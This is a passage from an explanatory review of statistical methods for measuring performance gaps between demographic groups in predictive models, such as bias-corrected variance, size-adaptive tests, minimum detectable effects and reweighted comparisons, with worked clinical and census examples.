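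Analysts can also calculate beforehand how many deaths a comparison requires. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.10 between two groups with rates near 0.70, the data must include about 330 deaths in each group. If 1% of people die during the prediction period, that is 33,000 people per group and almost 400,000 for twelve groups. National registers are large enough, but few hospital test sets are.

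### Why summaries of disparity come out too high

When there are dozens of groups, analysts often reduce their scores to one number, such as the difference between the best and worst group or the average distance from the mean. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) finds that six such summaries, drawn from research papers, software and general statistics, all exaggerate the true differences.

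The reason is that chance errors spread the scores out. If every group has a true rate of 0.70, some observed rates will be above it and some below. In an average these errors cancel, but in a measure of spread they accumulate because a deviation in either direction counts as disparity. For the variance, Lum and colleagues give the exact size of the effect. With K groups, true rates μ, observed rates Y and a standard error σ for each group:

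expected variance of Y = variance of μ + average of σ²

In the example with twelve groups, the true variance is zero, but the expected variance of the observed rates is 0.0725², or 0.00525. A reader who took the square root would conclude that the groups typically differ from the mean by about 0.07.

Measured differences between groups are exaggerated most when the groups are small, so it is risky to compare attributes that have different numbers of groups. In one simulation, Lum and colleagues split 5,000 people into between 5 and 150 equal groups, and the exaggeration increased with the number of groups. A model could therefore appear less fair by language, with 40 groups, than by age, with 15, even if the true differences were the same. A breakdown by age and sex together will also tend to look worse than one by age alone.

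To correct for this, the analyst estimates each group's σ², subtracts the average of these estimates from the observed variance, and treats a negative result as zero. The correction dates from 1954, and researchers use it in meta-analysis to tell real differences between studies from noise.

### Why the bootstrap does not help

An obvious way to allow for chance is the bootstrap, but it treats the observed rates as if they were the true ones, and those already contain chance errors. Each new draw from the test set then adds a second round. For a group with n people and a true rate μ, the variance of a bootstrapped rate around μ is:

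2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

The first term is twice the original noise variance, and the second is tiny unless n is very small. With 40 deaths and a rate of 0.70, the noise variance rises from 0.0053 to 0.0104. Subtracting the ordinary correction from each bootstrap draw therefore removes only about half the noise. Lum and colleagues propose subtracting the larger amount, which they call double correction.

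This check used simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups. The table shows how often the 95% interval contained the true variance, which should happen about 95% of the time.

| Simulated groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true rate, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Same true rate, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Different true rates, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
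| Different true rates, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The researchers then used the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark with records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a model to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year and compared its results across five racial groups, eight age bands and the 40 combinations of race and age. Some groups were very small. The oldest age band, for example, made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people, and only those who earn more than $50,000 count towards its true positive rate.

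The uncorrected intervals for the variance in true positive rates excluded zero for both race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included it. The uncorrected result is weak evidence of disparity, because the variance is above zero whenever any two observed rates differ, so its bootstrap interval will exclude zero for almost any data. The corrected result shows that this test set is too small to determine whether the model performs equally well for all groups.

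The correction estimates a group's noise from its observed rate, as Y(1 − Y)/n. For a group of one person, Y is either 0 or 1, so the estimate is always zero and the noisiest groups get no correction. (The smallest groups in the simulations had ten people.) A variance also reveals little about any one group. If 39 groups have a rate of 0.70 and one has 0.40, the standard deviation is only 0.05. The corrected variance is useful for choosing between models, but it could easily miss a failure like the ones in *Gender Shades*.

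### Tests and measures that allow for group size

In many audits, a model counts as unfair when a gap between groups exceeds a fixed limit, such as 0.2, regardless of group size. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) replace the limit with a statistical test that compares each group with everyone else. They describe the test mainly for the share of people who receive a favorable decision, but it also works for other measures, including true positive rates.

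The test uses a standard large-sample method when there are at least 30 favorable and 30 unfavorable decisions both inside and outside the group. Otherwise, it uses Bayesian inference, which starts by treating all rates as equally plausible, updates on the observed counts, and draws thousands of possible values for the gap. If the middle 95% of those values excludes zero, the gap counts as a violation.

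The method also shows when a group is too small for any test. If a model turns down 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them turned down, before the test can detect discrimination against it. This is because 35 people chosen at random would all be turned down with a probability of 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%. If the model turns down 30% of applicants, a group of ten needs six refusals. Likewise, if a model misses 30% of deaths overall, a group with ten deaths needs about six misses before there is good evidence that the model does worse for that group.

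A test gives only a yes or no, so it doesn't distinguish a slight disparity from a large one. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which builds on the test of Ferrara and colleagues, proposes a measure called significant excess, the distance from zero to the nearest end of the confidence interval. A gap of 0.20 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.35 has a significant excess of 0.05. The same gap with an interval from −0.05 to 0.45 has none, because the interval includes zero. The paper also uses this idea in a training method that penalizes a model mainly for well-supported gaps, so that it doesn't sacrifice accuracy to remove differences that are only noise.

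Significant excess corrects the exaggeration that Lum and colleagues found, but it can understate differences between groups instead. Very small groups nearly always score zero, however poorly the model performs for them. Because the overall measure is an average across groups, splitting people into smaller groups tends to make the same model look fairer. A developer who reports significant excess should therefore also report how many groups were too small to count.

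One way to do that is to give the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap that a test would have a good chance of finding. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, calculate it from the number of people with the outcome in the smallest group, n:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / n)

The 2.8 corresponds to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. With 40 deaths in the smallest group, the result is 0.29, so the twelve-group breakdown above could reliably reveal only very large gaps.

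KAISEN is a procedure for auditing clinical models, and its authors tested it on artificial patients with 16 diseases and 15 attributes. The gap they measured is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates. Three results show why it needs the minimum beside it:

| Attribute | Average gap | Minimum detectable effect | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0.51 | 0.29 | 16 of 16 |
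| Age | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Race and insurance combined | 0.70 | 1.02 | Not tested |

The age result offers little reassurance, because the audit could easily have missed a gap more than twice as large. For race and insurance combined, the smallest group had only about three patients with the disease, and the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect is larger than 1, the largest gap possible. The biggest gap in the study is therefore also among the least certain. Roy and colleagues therefore make no claims about their combined groups.

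The minimum is only a rough guide, however. Twelve of the 15 attributes had average gaps below their minimum, yet seven of those twelve had significant gaps in all 16 diseases. This is partly because a gap somewhat below the minimum still has a fair chance of being significant. The formula also assumes that both groups are as small as the smallest one and covers only true positive rates. The largest gap may instead be between bigger groups or in false positive rates, for which there is more data. The patients are artificial, so these results concern the audit procedure and are not evidence about disparities in real hospitals.

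### Sharing information between groups

All the methods so far judge each group mainly on its own data. An alternative is a random-effects model, which Lum and colleagues recommend comparing with their own method. It assumes that the groups' true rates vary around a common average, and it moves each observed rate towards that average, by more when the group has less data. The weight on a group's own rate is:

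variance of the true rates / (variance of the true rates + σ²)

Suppose the average true positive rate is 0.70, the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.05, and one group has an observed rate of 0.50. If the group had 40 deaths, its observed rate gets a weight of about a third, and the estimate moves up to 0.64. If it had 400 deaths, the weight is 0.83 and the estimate is 0.53. Across many groups, these estimates are more accurate on average than the raw rates, and analysts who use them are much less likely to report a disparity that is only noise.

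Sharing information between groups can mislead when a small group really is different. A model that adds one effect for sex and one for skin type would have predicted an error rate of 5.9% for darker-skinned women on Face++. To predict the true rate of 34.5%, the model would need a separate effect for the combination, and a small group provides little data for estimating one. Sharing information works best when the separate effects roughly add up, but the main reason to report results for intersectional groups is that sometimes they don't. It therefore makes sense to publish the raw counts alongside the adjusted estimates.

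### Should small groups count for less?

Many analysts deal with small groups by leaving them out. Lum and colleagues object that this can further marginalize people who are already marginalized. Kearns and colleagues keep small groups in but multiply each group's gap by its share of the population, and they require the result to stay below a limit:

share of the population × |score for the group − score for everyone| < limit

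The weighting has a sound statistical purpose. A tiny group's score is very uncertain, but multiplying the group's gap by its small share leaves a weighted gap with little error.

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that this lowers the standard of fairness for the people who most need protection. With a limit of 0.01, a model could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up less than 1% of the population, right about everyone else, and still pass. Disadvantaged groups also tend to be underrepresented in data, so a group may be small in the dataset without being small in the population.

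The rule can also penalize developers for collecting more data on a group, which is usually the best way to improve predictions for it. Suppose a model is right 15% of the time for a group and 85% of the time overall, a gap of 0.70. If the group is 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007, and the model passes. If the developer collects more data until the group is 20% of the total, and the accuracies don't change, the weighted gap rises to 0.14 and the model fails.

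But treating small groups like large ones doesn't work either, since their observed scores mean so little. Himmelreich and colleagues respond by changing the question. Instead of asking whether all groups have equal scores, they ask whether every group's score reaches some minimum, c. They offer two versions. The "optimist" presumes that the model is fair until the data prove otherwise, and the "pessimist" presumes the opposite. For a group with score m and n observations:

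optimist: c = the lowest value, over all groups, of m + 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

pessimist: c = the lowest value, over all groups, of m − 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

Every group faces the same standard, and uncertainty about small groups shows up in the distance between the two answers. Applying the formulas to true positive rates shows how well this works:

| Deaths the model finds | Rate | Pessimist | Optimist |
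|---|---|---|---|
| 280 of 400 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 28 of 40 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 of 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first three rows are sensible. The last two are absurd, because the formula gives no uncertainty when the model finds every death or none. Two missed deaths would be enough for even the optimist to condemn the model. Wilson's method would fix this flaw while keeping the underlying idea. The pessimist's figure for 5 of 5 would be about 0.65, and the optimist's for 0 of 2 would be about 0.57. The formulas also don't adjust for the number of groups. With 100 groups of 40 deaths, all with a true rate of 0.70, the unluckiest group would typically bring the optimist's figure down to about 0.65. Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge the need for a correction and present their formulas as illustrations.

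A more basic objection is that a minimum can hide a large gap. In *Gender Shades*, Microsoft's program was right for 79% of darker-skinned women and for every lighter-skinned man. It meets a minimum of 75% for all four groups by the pessimist's formula, so anyone who considered 75% good enough would have to call it fair. A minimum is a reasonable safety requirement, but it doesn't replace comparing groups.

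The optimist's version also has an incentive problem, as its inventors recognize. If a model is right half the time for a group, the optimist's figure is 0.76 with 10 observations and 0.53 with 1,000, so a developer can get a higher figure by collecting less test data. Himmelreich and colleagues found that both figures tended to rise with more data on widely used datasets, and they take this as a sign that the incentive isn't a problem in practice. But they also trained the models on more data each time, so the models themselves could have improved. A developer who has finished training would still have a reason not to collect more test data. The pessimist's version has the better incentive, since more test data usually raises its figure. It is also the more sensible presumption for a model that affects people's health.

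### Inconclusive results

MOTOR, a model that predicts how long it will be until a patient has an event such as a stroke, shows how easily a lack of data can pass for good news. Steinberg, Fries and colleagues (2023), in *MOTOR*, checked whether it was better than an older method, a random survival forest, within each demographic group. They used the C statistic, a relative of the AUROC for predictions of when something will happen, and averaged it across tasks. Some of the results were:

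| Group | Older method | MOTOR | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.799 | 0.856 | 0.058 (0.049 to 0.067) |
| White | 0.788 | 0.850 | 0.062 (0.054 to 0.070) |
| African American | 0.761 | 0.834 | 0.073 (0.006 to 0.132) |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 0.841 | 0.914 | 0.073 (−0.044 to 0.154) |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.810 | 0.787 | −0.022 (−0.209 to 0.171) |

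The differences are between two models' scores on the same people, so they don't measure the gap between groups. MOTOR scored slightly lower than the older method for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. Steinberg and colleagues call this the one exception to MOTOR's better performance and note that it is within the margin of error.

The interval for the difference between MOTOR and the older method is very wide for American Indian patients. MOTOR could be much worse for them, much better, or better by the same 0.06 as for most other groups. The interval is about 21 times as wide as the one for women, which suggests that the researchers had several hundred times as much data on women. The result is therefore not good evidence about whether MOTOR harms American Indian patients. MOTOR's highest score in any group, 0.914, is for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients, but it calls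 for the same caution because the interval for the difference there also includes zero.

According to the model card, which is more direct than the main text, the data include few American Indian and Native Hawaiian patients, and the researchers' ability to validate the model for them "is poor".

Showing that two models or two groups perform about equally well requires a different test from showing that they differ. The analyst first decides how large a difference would be too small to matter, for example 0.03 in either direction, and then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within those limits. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the interval extends about 0.19 on each side of the estimate. Even if the true difference were zero, narrowing the interval to 0.03 on each side would take about 40 times as much data, which probably means combining records from many hospitals.

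## Gaps that even the best possible predictor would show

More data would narrow the confidence intervals for MOTOR's scores, but it wouldn't necessarily make the scores equal. Even the best possible predictor, a model that returns the true probability of the outcome given the information it has, can score differently for different groups, as in the two-age example. In 2025, Pfohl and colleagues classified the ways groups can differ, worked out which fairness criterion the best possible predictor meets in each case, and tested a comparison that adjusts for the differences.

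### What the argument assumes

Pfohl and colleagues assume that accurate prediction for every group is a fair goal. This assumption is reasonable when people at higher risk benefit more from treatment and there is enough treatment for everyone. A clinic that offers statins to anyone with a high risk of heart disease roughly meets these conditions. A hospital that allocates donor livers doesn't, because there aren't enough livers for every patient who needs one.

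They also assume that the recorded outcomes are correct and, until later in the paper, that the people in the data represent those who will use the model's predictions. A gap that arises under these assumptions can't be caused by a small sample, a bad model or faulty records.

The best possible predictor can be group-blind or group-aware. The group-blind version estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of the outcome given a person's characteristics X, such as blood pressure or symptoms. The group-aware version also uses the person's group A, so it estimates P(Y = 1 | X, A). Both are calibrated for the population as a whole, but only the group-aware version is guaranteed to be calibrated within each group.

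### Four ways in which groups can differ

Even the best possible predictor can have different error rates across groups when a risk factor is more common in one group than another. Suppose 20% of people with high blood pressure have a stroke and 5% of everyone else, whatever their sex, but half of the men have high blood pressure and only a fifth of the women. The best possible predictor returns risks of 20% and 5%. If a clinic flags everyone with high blood pressure, the true positive rate is 0.80 for men and 0.50 for women, and the false positive rates are 0.46 and 0.17. Separation fails because these rates differ by sex, but sufficiency holds because a score of 20% means a 20% risk for both sexes. Adding sex to the model would not change its predictions, since men and women with the same blood pressure status have the same risk.

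People with the same recorded characteristics can also have different risks. Suppose 30% of people smoke in each of two equally large towns, but one town has a dusty factory that the health records don't mention. Lung disease affects 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers there, compared with 10% and 2% in the other town. A group-blind model predicts a 20% risk for every smoker and a 6% risk for every non-smoker. These predictions are too low in the factory town and too high in the other, so sufficiency fails. Adding the town to the model corrects the risks, but the AUROC stays at 0.66 in the factory town and 0.70 in the other because the ranking of people within each town doesn't change.

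A difference in base rate can also cause a model that satisfies one fairness criterion to violate another. Suppose an infection affects 20% of school staff and 5% of office workers, and causes a fever in 80% of infected people in both groups, while 10% of uninfected people have a fever for other reasons. A group-blind model that predicts infection from fever has the same true and false positive rates in both groups, so it satisfies separation. It violates sufficiency, since 67% of feverish school staff have the infection but only 30% of feverish office workers do. A group-aware model predicts those two risks and satisfies sufficiency. But at a threshold of 50% it violates separation, because it flags only feverish school staff and misses every infected office worker.

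Finally, a condition can present differently across groups. Suppose 10% of both younger and older emergency patients are having a heart attack. Chest pain occurs in 90% of the younger patients having one, 60% of the older patients having one, and 20% of the other patients in each group. A model that flags chest pain misses more heart attacks among older patients and has lower precision for them (0.25 against 0.33), so it satisfies neither criterion. A group-aware model satisfies sufficiency, but it can't make chest pain a more reliable sign in older people. *CIPHER* (2026), a study of fairness in medical imaging, similarly notes that a collapsed lung can look different on an X-ray of a smaller chest.

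The table shows which criterion the best possible predictor is sure to satisfy.

| Groups differ in | Technical name | Group-blind | Group-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristics | Covariate shift | Sufficiency | Sufficiency |
| Outcome given characteristics | Outcome shift | Neither | Sufficiency |
| Base rate | Label shift | Separation | Sufficiency |
| Presentation | Presentation shift | Neither | Sufficiency |

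When groups differ in several ways at once, only the group-aware version is sure to satisfy sufficiency. A model may satisfy more criteria than the table lists by coincidence, but none of these settings guarantees equal performance on every measure. In the infection example, the group-blind model's true and false positive rates are each equal across groups, but its precision differs.

A simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the base-rate case with a group-aware predictor. When the two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%, a score calibrated in both has different error rates for them at every threshold.

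life2vec receives each person's sex, so it is group-aware in a breakdown by sex. A perfect version of it would satisfy sufficiency for men and women, but there is no reason to expect that its true positive rates would be equal.

### Prognosis and diagnosis

In the stroke and factory examples, the model predicts an outcome from its causes, as prognosis usually does. In the infection and heart attack examples, it infers a disease from its effects, as diagnosis usually does. Van Amsterdam (2024) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that the direction of prediction determines which performance measure stays stable when the mix of patients changes.

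His argument concerns different clinics, but it also applies to demographic groups. A specialist center may see more high-risk patients than a family doctor. If patients with the same risk factors have the same risk in both places, a well-calibrated prognostic model stays calibrated, but its AUROC normally changes. If a disease is more common at the center but produces the same symptoms, a diagnostic model's AUROC stays the same, but the model is no longer calibrated.

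Van Amsterdam tested part of this on 1,170 studies that re-evaluated heart disease models on new patients. He compared each model's AUROC on the new patients with its AUROC in the original study. The variance of the relative change was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as his argument implies. But only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models, and he couldn't test the half of the theory about calibration because there were no usable data on it.

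If the theory is right, a difference in AUROC between groups is unsurprising for a prognostic model, and a difference in calibration is a better reason to investigate. However, real models often don't fit clearly into the prognostic or diagnostic type, because they use both causes and effects as predictors. A diagnostic model may use age, a cause of many diseases, together with symptoms, which are effects.

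### The adjusted comparison

Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to check whether a particular difference between groups accounts for a performance gap. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, and a model is right on 95% of simple cases and 70% of complex cases in every group.

| | Simple cases | Complex cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 800 | 200 | 0.90 |
| Group 2 | 400 | 600 | 0.80 |
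| Everyone | 1,200 | 800 | 0.85 |

The analyst first chooses a control variable, V, which here is whether a case is simple or complex. The analyst then reweights the whole population to have the same mix of cases as one of the groups. Each person's weight is the probability of belonging to that group given V. To match group 2, simple cases get a weight of 400/1,200 = 1/3 and complex cases get 600/800 = 3/4, which gives the equivalent of 400 simple and 600 complex cases.

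The analyst then compares the group's score with the reweighted population's score:

T = score in the group − score in the reweighted population

For group 2, the reweighted accuracy is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.80, so T is zero. T is also zero for group 1 (0.90 − 0.90). The mix of cases accounts for the entire gap of 0.10.

If V consists of many characteristics, the analyst can't simply count people of each type. Pfohl and colleagues instead train a second model to predict a person's group from V and use its probabilities as the weights. A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for T.

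T can understate the difference in accuracy between groups. Suppose the model is right on only 60% of complex cases in group 2, but still on 70% in group 1. Group 2's accuracy is then 0.74 and the reweighted population's is 0.755, so T is only −0.015. T is this small because the population includes group 2, which supplies three-quarters of the complex cases. Reweighting group 1 alone to match group 2 gives an accuracy of 0.80, which is 0.06 higher than group 2's. Pfohl and colleagues mention this direct comparison but point out that its weights can become extreme when a type of patient is rare in one group and common in the other. Their own weights are always between 0 and 1.

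### Choosing the control variable

The meaning of the result depends on V. If V is the set of characteristics that a group-blind model uses, a nonzero T is evidence that people with the same characteristics have different risks in different groups. That would happen in the factory example but not in the stroke example. A nonzero T also suggests that the model lacks relevant information, and that adding group membership would improve its predictions.

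Controlling for the outcome Y removes the gap when groups differ only in base rate and the model is group-blind. Controlling for the score R compares people with the same score, which tests for sufficiency. The best group-aware model passes this test in all four settings, so any gaps in its performance come from differences in how risk is distributed within each group. This is a more general form of infra-marginality.

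Sometimes a person's characteristics almost reveal their group. For example, someone with a record of pregnancy care is usually a woman. A group-blind model can then behave as if it were group-aware, and controlling for characteristics will appear to explain any gap, whatever its cause. This is because nearly everyone with a large weight belongs to the group, so the analyst is comparing the group with itself. An analyst should therefore check how well the characteristics predict the group before relying on a T near zero.

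### Splitting a gap into three parts

In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) developed a related method to explain why a model does worse in a new place than where it was trained. They reweight the people from both places to a shared mix that gives the most weight to types of people who are common in both. If a type makes up a share p of the people in one place and q in the other, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to pq / (p + q).

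In the example, this gives 0.8 × 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.267 for simple cases and 0.2 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.15 for complex ones, so the shared mix has 64% simple cases. With accuracy on complex cases at 70% in group 1 and 60% in group 2, the gap splits as follows:

| | Simple cases | Error rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 as it is | 80% | 0.100 | |
| Group 1, shared mix | 64% | 0.140 | +0.040 |
| Group 2, shared mix | 64% | 0.176 | +0.036 |
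| Group 2 as it is | 40% | 0.260 | +0.084 |

Only the middle change, 0.036, compares the two groups on the same mix of cases. The other two come from the difference in mix, and Cai and colleagues concede that the division between those two can be somewhat arbitrary. Their comparison avoids extreme weights and doesn't dilute the gap by including the group in its own reference population. But it gives little weight to types of people who are common in only one group, and an auditor may be most worried about those people.

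Their experiments with census data show how the split can guide improvements. A model trained on West Virginia data to predict employment was right 70% of the time in that state and 61% of the time in Maryland. The middle part of the split was large, which suggested that the model lacked a relevant characteristic. The researchers had deliberately left out education, and adding it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

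In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone. Most of the drop in accuracy came from people unlike those in the training data, and adding people of all ages to that data raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included other ages but overrepresented young people, reweighting it raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. A gap due to the mix of people can therefore still be a fault in the model, and fixing it sometimes requires no new data.

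### The simulations

Pfohl and colleagues checked their theory on artificial data, where they knew exactly how the groups differed. They simulated each of the four differences, two combinations of them, and a case in which the characteristic almost reveals the group. In each setting they compared a group-blind model, a group-aware model and separate models for each group, training on 50,000 simulated people and testing on another 20,000.

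Adding group membership improved predictions in every setting except when groups differed only in their characteristics or when the characteristic almost revealed the group, the two cases where theory implied it wouldn't help. The improvement was in log loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions. The true positive rate often improved while the false positive rate got worse, or the reverse, so an analyst who looked at only one could have reached the wrong conclusion.

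Group-aware models were calibrated in every group and satisfied sufficiency in all settings. For group-blind models, controlling for characteristics removed the gaps in log loss only in the two settings where group membership didn't help. Controlling for the outcome removed the gaps only when the groups differed in nothing but base rate.

The simulations are good evidence that the method works when a model fits well and the groups differ sharply. In one simulation, for example, a higher value of the characteristic made the outcome more likely in one group and less likely in the other. Real groups don't usually differ so sharply, and real models use far more than one characteristic.

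### Income and public insurance

The researchers then used US Census Bureau survey records for California from 2013 to 2018. One task was to predict which working adults earned more than $50,000 a year. The other was to predict which people aged 65 or under with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance. The table shows the base rates, which differ widely by race and ethnicity.

| Group | Earn over $50,000 | Have public insurance |
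|---|---|---|
| White | 50% | 30% |
| Asian | 45% | 29% |
| Multiracial | 37% | 32% |
| Black | 33% | 51% |
| Other | 30% | 40% |
| Hispanic | 20% | 39% |

For public insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. Differences in the other characteristics generally didn't explain the performance gaps, and the group-blind model violated sufficiency for nearly all groups, although the miscalibration was small. So people of different ethnicities had different chances of having public insurance even when their age, education, disability and employment were similar. The data don't show why, but the cause may be an unrecorded difference, such as whether people's employers offered private insurance.

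For income, adding race and ethnicity helped only a little, and the other characteristics explained more of the gaps. The group-blind model violated sufficiency only for the "Other" group, which combines American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander people. Adding group membership to the shared model didn't fix this, but training a separate model for that group did.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model fit this group poorly because the data included so few of its members. That seems likely, since they made up less than 1% of the 950,000 people in the income task, so a shared model gains very little overall accuracy from learning a pattern that applies only to them. The result also shows that telling a model which group a person belongs to isn't enough to make it the best possible predictor for that group.

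### What changes under selection bias

So far we have assumed that the people in the data represent the intended population. Selection bias breaks this assumption, and its effect depends on what determines who is in the data.

If selection into a study depends only on people's characteristics or group membership, the best model that uses both still works for everyone. Suppose a study recruits twice as many smokers as it should. A smoker in the study has the same risk as a smoker outside it, so the predictions remain correct. Average performance can still change, because the study has a different mix of people.

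If selection into the data depends only on the outcome, the predicted risks are wrong, but group-aware scores are wrong in the same way for every group. In one simulation, the data included 80% of people with the outcome and 40% of people without it. This doubles the odds of the outcome, so a true risk of 10% looks like 18%. The model isn't calibrated for the full population, but it satisfies sufficiency because a given score corresponds to the same risk in each group. The life2vec researchers probably included extra deaths, which would have this kind of effect if the researchers chose those deaths without regard to anything else.

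Selection becomes dangerous when it depends on the outcome together with group membership or other characteristics. In another simulation, the data included 80% of the people without the outcome in each group, but 50% of the people with it in the first group and 25% in the second. A person with a true risk of 20% would then get a score of about 14% in the first group and 7% in the second. An ordinary test wouldn't reveal this, because both scores would look correct on a test set with the same selection bias. UK Biobank's recruitment has a similar problem because people had to survive long enough to join.

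*CIPHER* argues that in medical imaging a patient's chance of being in the data can depend on group and disease together, which concentrates errors in particular combinations of the two, such as one form of a disease in one group. Breaking results down by group alone could easily miss these errors.

Sometimes everyone is in the data but only some people have a known outcome. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a hospital has no biopsy result for patients it didn't biopsy. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers filling in the missing outcomes with predictions. The error in a group's average outcome is then the group's rejection rate multiplied by the average prediction error among those rejected. Suppose a bank rejects 50% of one group and 20% of another, and the filled-in outcomes overstate repayment by 10 percentage points in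 both. The estimated average repayment rate is then 5 points too high in the first group and 2 points in the second, which creates a false difference of 3 points.

No reweighting of the available data can correct such errors unless the analyst has outside information about how the selection worked.

### Objections

The most serious technical objection is that the adjusted comparison can't distinguish a poorly fitted model from a group that is inherently harder to predict. In the first version of the simple-and-complex example, T is zero whether 70% is the best achievable accuracy on complex cases or the result of training on too few of them. If better training could raise that accuracy to 90%, the groups' overall accuracies would be 0.94 and 0.92, and the gap between them would shrink from 0.10 to 0.02.

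Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. When groups differ only in their characteristics, even a very bad group-blind model has a T of zero after the analyst controls for those characteristics. Controlling for the score doesn't solve the problem, because a poor model can satisfy sufficiency, as with the bank that ignored income and credit history. The best remedy is to train stronger models, or models with more data on the group, and check whether the gap shrinks. A smaller gap can prove that the original model was poor, but if the gap remains, a still better model might close it.

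The method in *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) searches for subgroups with unusual performance and divides the differences into systematic bias and variance. This distinguishes a model whose predictions are consistently too low for a group from one whose errors there are more scattered. But scattered errors can come from poor training as well as from outcomes that are hard to predict, so the division only partly answers the objection.

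One moral objection to adjusting for case complexity is that unfair treatment may have caused the difference in complexity. Suppose group 2 has a larger share of complex cases because its members wait longer for a diagnosis. If doctors diagnosed them as early as members of group 1, 80% of their cases would be simple and the model's accuracy for them would be 0.90. The late diagnosis therefore causes the whole gap, but the adjusted comparison shows no gap, so the audit misses an injustice it should have found.

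The adjusted result is still useful because it suggests that the hospital should look at why diagnosis comes late before blaming the model for treating equally complex cases differently. But patients in group 2 still get worse predictions, and a report that gave only the adjusted figure would hide that. An analyst should publish both figures and explain how the groups came to differ in the control variable. *Understanding Subgroup Performance Differences of Fair Predictors Using Causal Models* (Pfohl, 2023), an earlier workshop paper, likewise warned that choosing control variables requires knowledge of the subject and that inappropriate ones can mislead.

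Analysts also rarely know which of the four differences they are dealing with. Pfohl and colleagues rightly reply that the comparison is still a valid test of whether performance depends on group once V is held constant. But a failed test has several possible explanations, including a missing characteristic, poor fit and errors in the recorded outcomes.

### Related work from 2026

No one seems to have published a direct reply to Pfohl and colleagues, but some recent audits face the same choices. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) describes a company's audit of its own system for prior authorization, in which an insurer decides in advance whether to cover a treatment. Each case falls under a medical guideline, and error rates differ between guidelines. The company therefore used a regression to compare demographic groups within the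 same guideline, for much the same purpose as reweighting. It also calculated the statistical power of its unadjusted comparisons and treated those with low power as inconclusive.

The guidelines are a sensible control if they reflect only which treatments people need, but a poor one if some patients fall under the error-prone guidelines because they received worse care earlier.

PRISM's AUROC falls with age. Shafiq and colleagues regard a different mix of cases as a possible cause, but not an established one. An adjusted comparison that reweights the age bands to the same mix of diagnostic questions would be a good way to test part of that explanation.

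*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) looks for subgroups in which predicted risks are too high or too low. The method repeatedly splits patients by their characteristics and estimates the miscalibration in each subgroup. Analysts can then test these estimates on independent data. Estimates for small subgroups can be unstable, so the method's developers recommend checking whether the pattern persists without the smallest ones. Miscalibration is a more useful target than unequal accuracy because, with correct outcomes and representative data, the best predictor that can use group membership is calibrated in every group. Differences in case mix therefore don't justify clear miscalibration.

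## How errors in the recorded outcome create and hide gaps

A breakdown compares predictions with recorded outcomes, which can be wrong, so even a calibration check is only as reliable as the records. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 200 are ill. Doctors record the illness for 90% of the ill people in group 1 but only 60% in group 2. One model reproduces the records exactly, and another identifies exactly the people who are really ill.

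| Model | Measure | Compared with | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the records | True positive rate | Records | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reproduces the records | True positive rate | Real illness | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Identifies the ill | Precision | Records | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Identifies the ill | Precision | Real illness | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first model matches the records perfectly in both groups, but it misses 10% of the ill people in group 1 and 40% in group 2. The second model makes no mistakes, but 40% of its flags in group 2 look like false alarms when checked against the records. An analyst with only the records would prefer the first model and might call the second one biased.

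This kind of error, which differs systematically between groups, is called label bias. If doctors recorded 75% of cases in both groups, the first model would miss a quarter of the ill people in each. That would be a serious fault, but it would not create a gap between the groups.

Label bias also reverses some of the previous section's advice. Giving a model each person's group normally makes its predicted risks more accurate. Here, if nothing else distinguishes people, a group-aware model predicts a risk of 18% in group 1 and 12% in group 2, which matches the records. A clinic that tests everyone with a predicted risk of at least 15% would then test all of group 1 and nobody in group 2. A group-blind model would predict 15% for everyone, which is too low but treats equally ill people alike.

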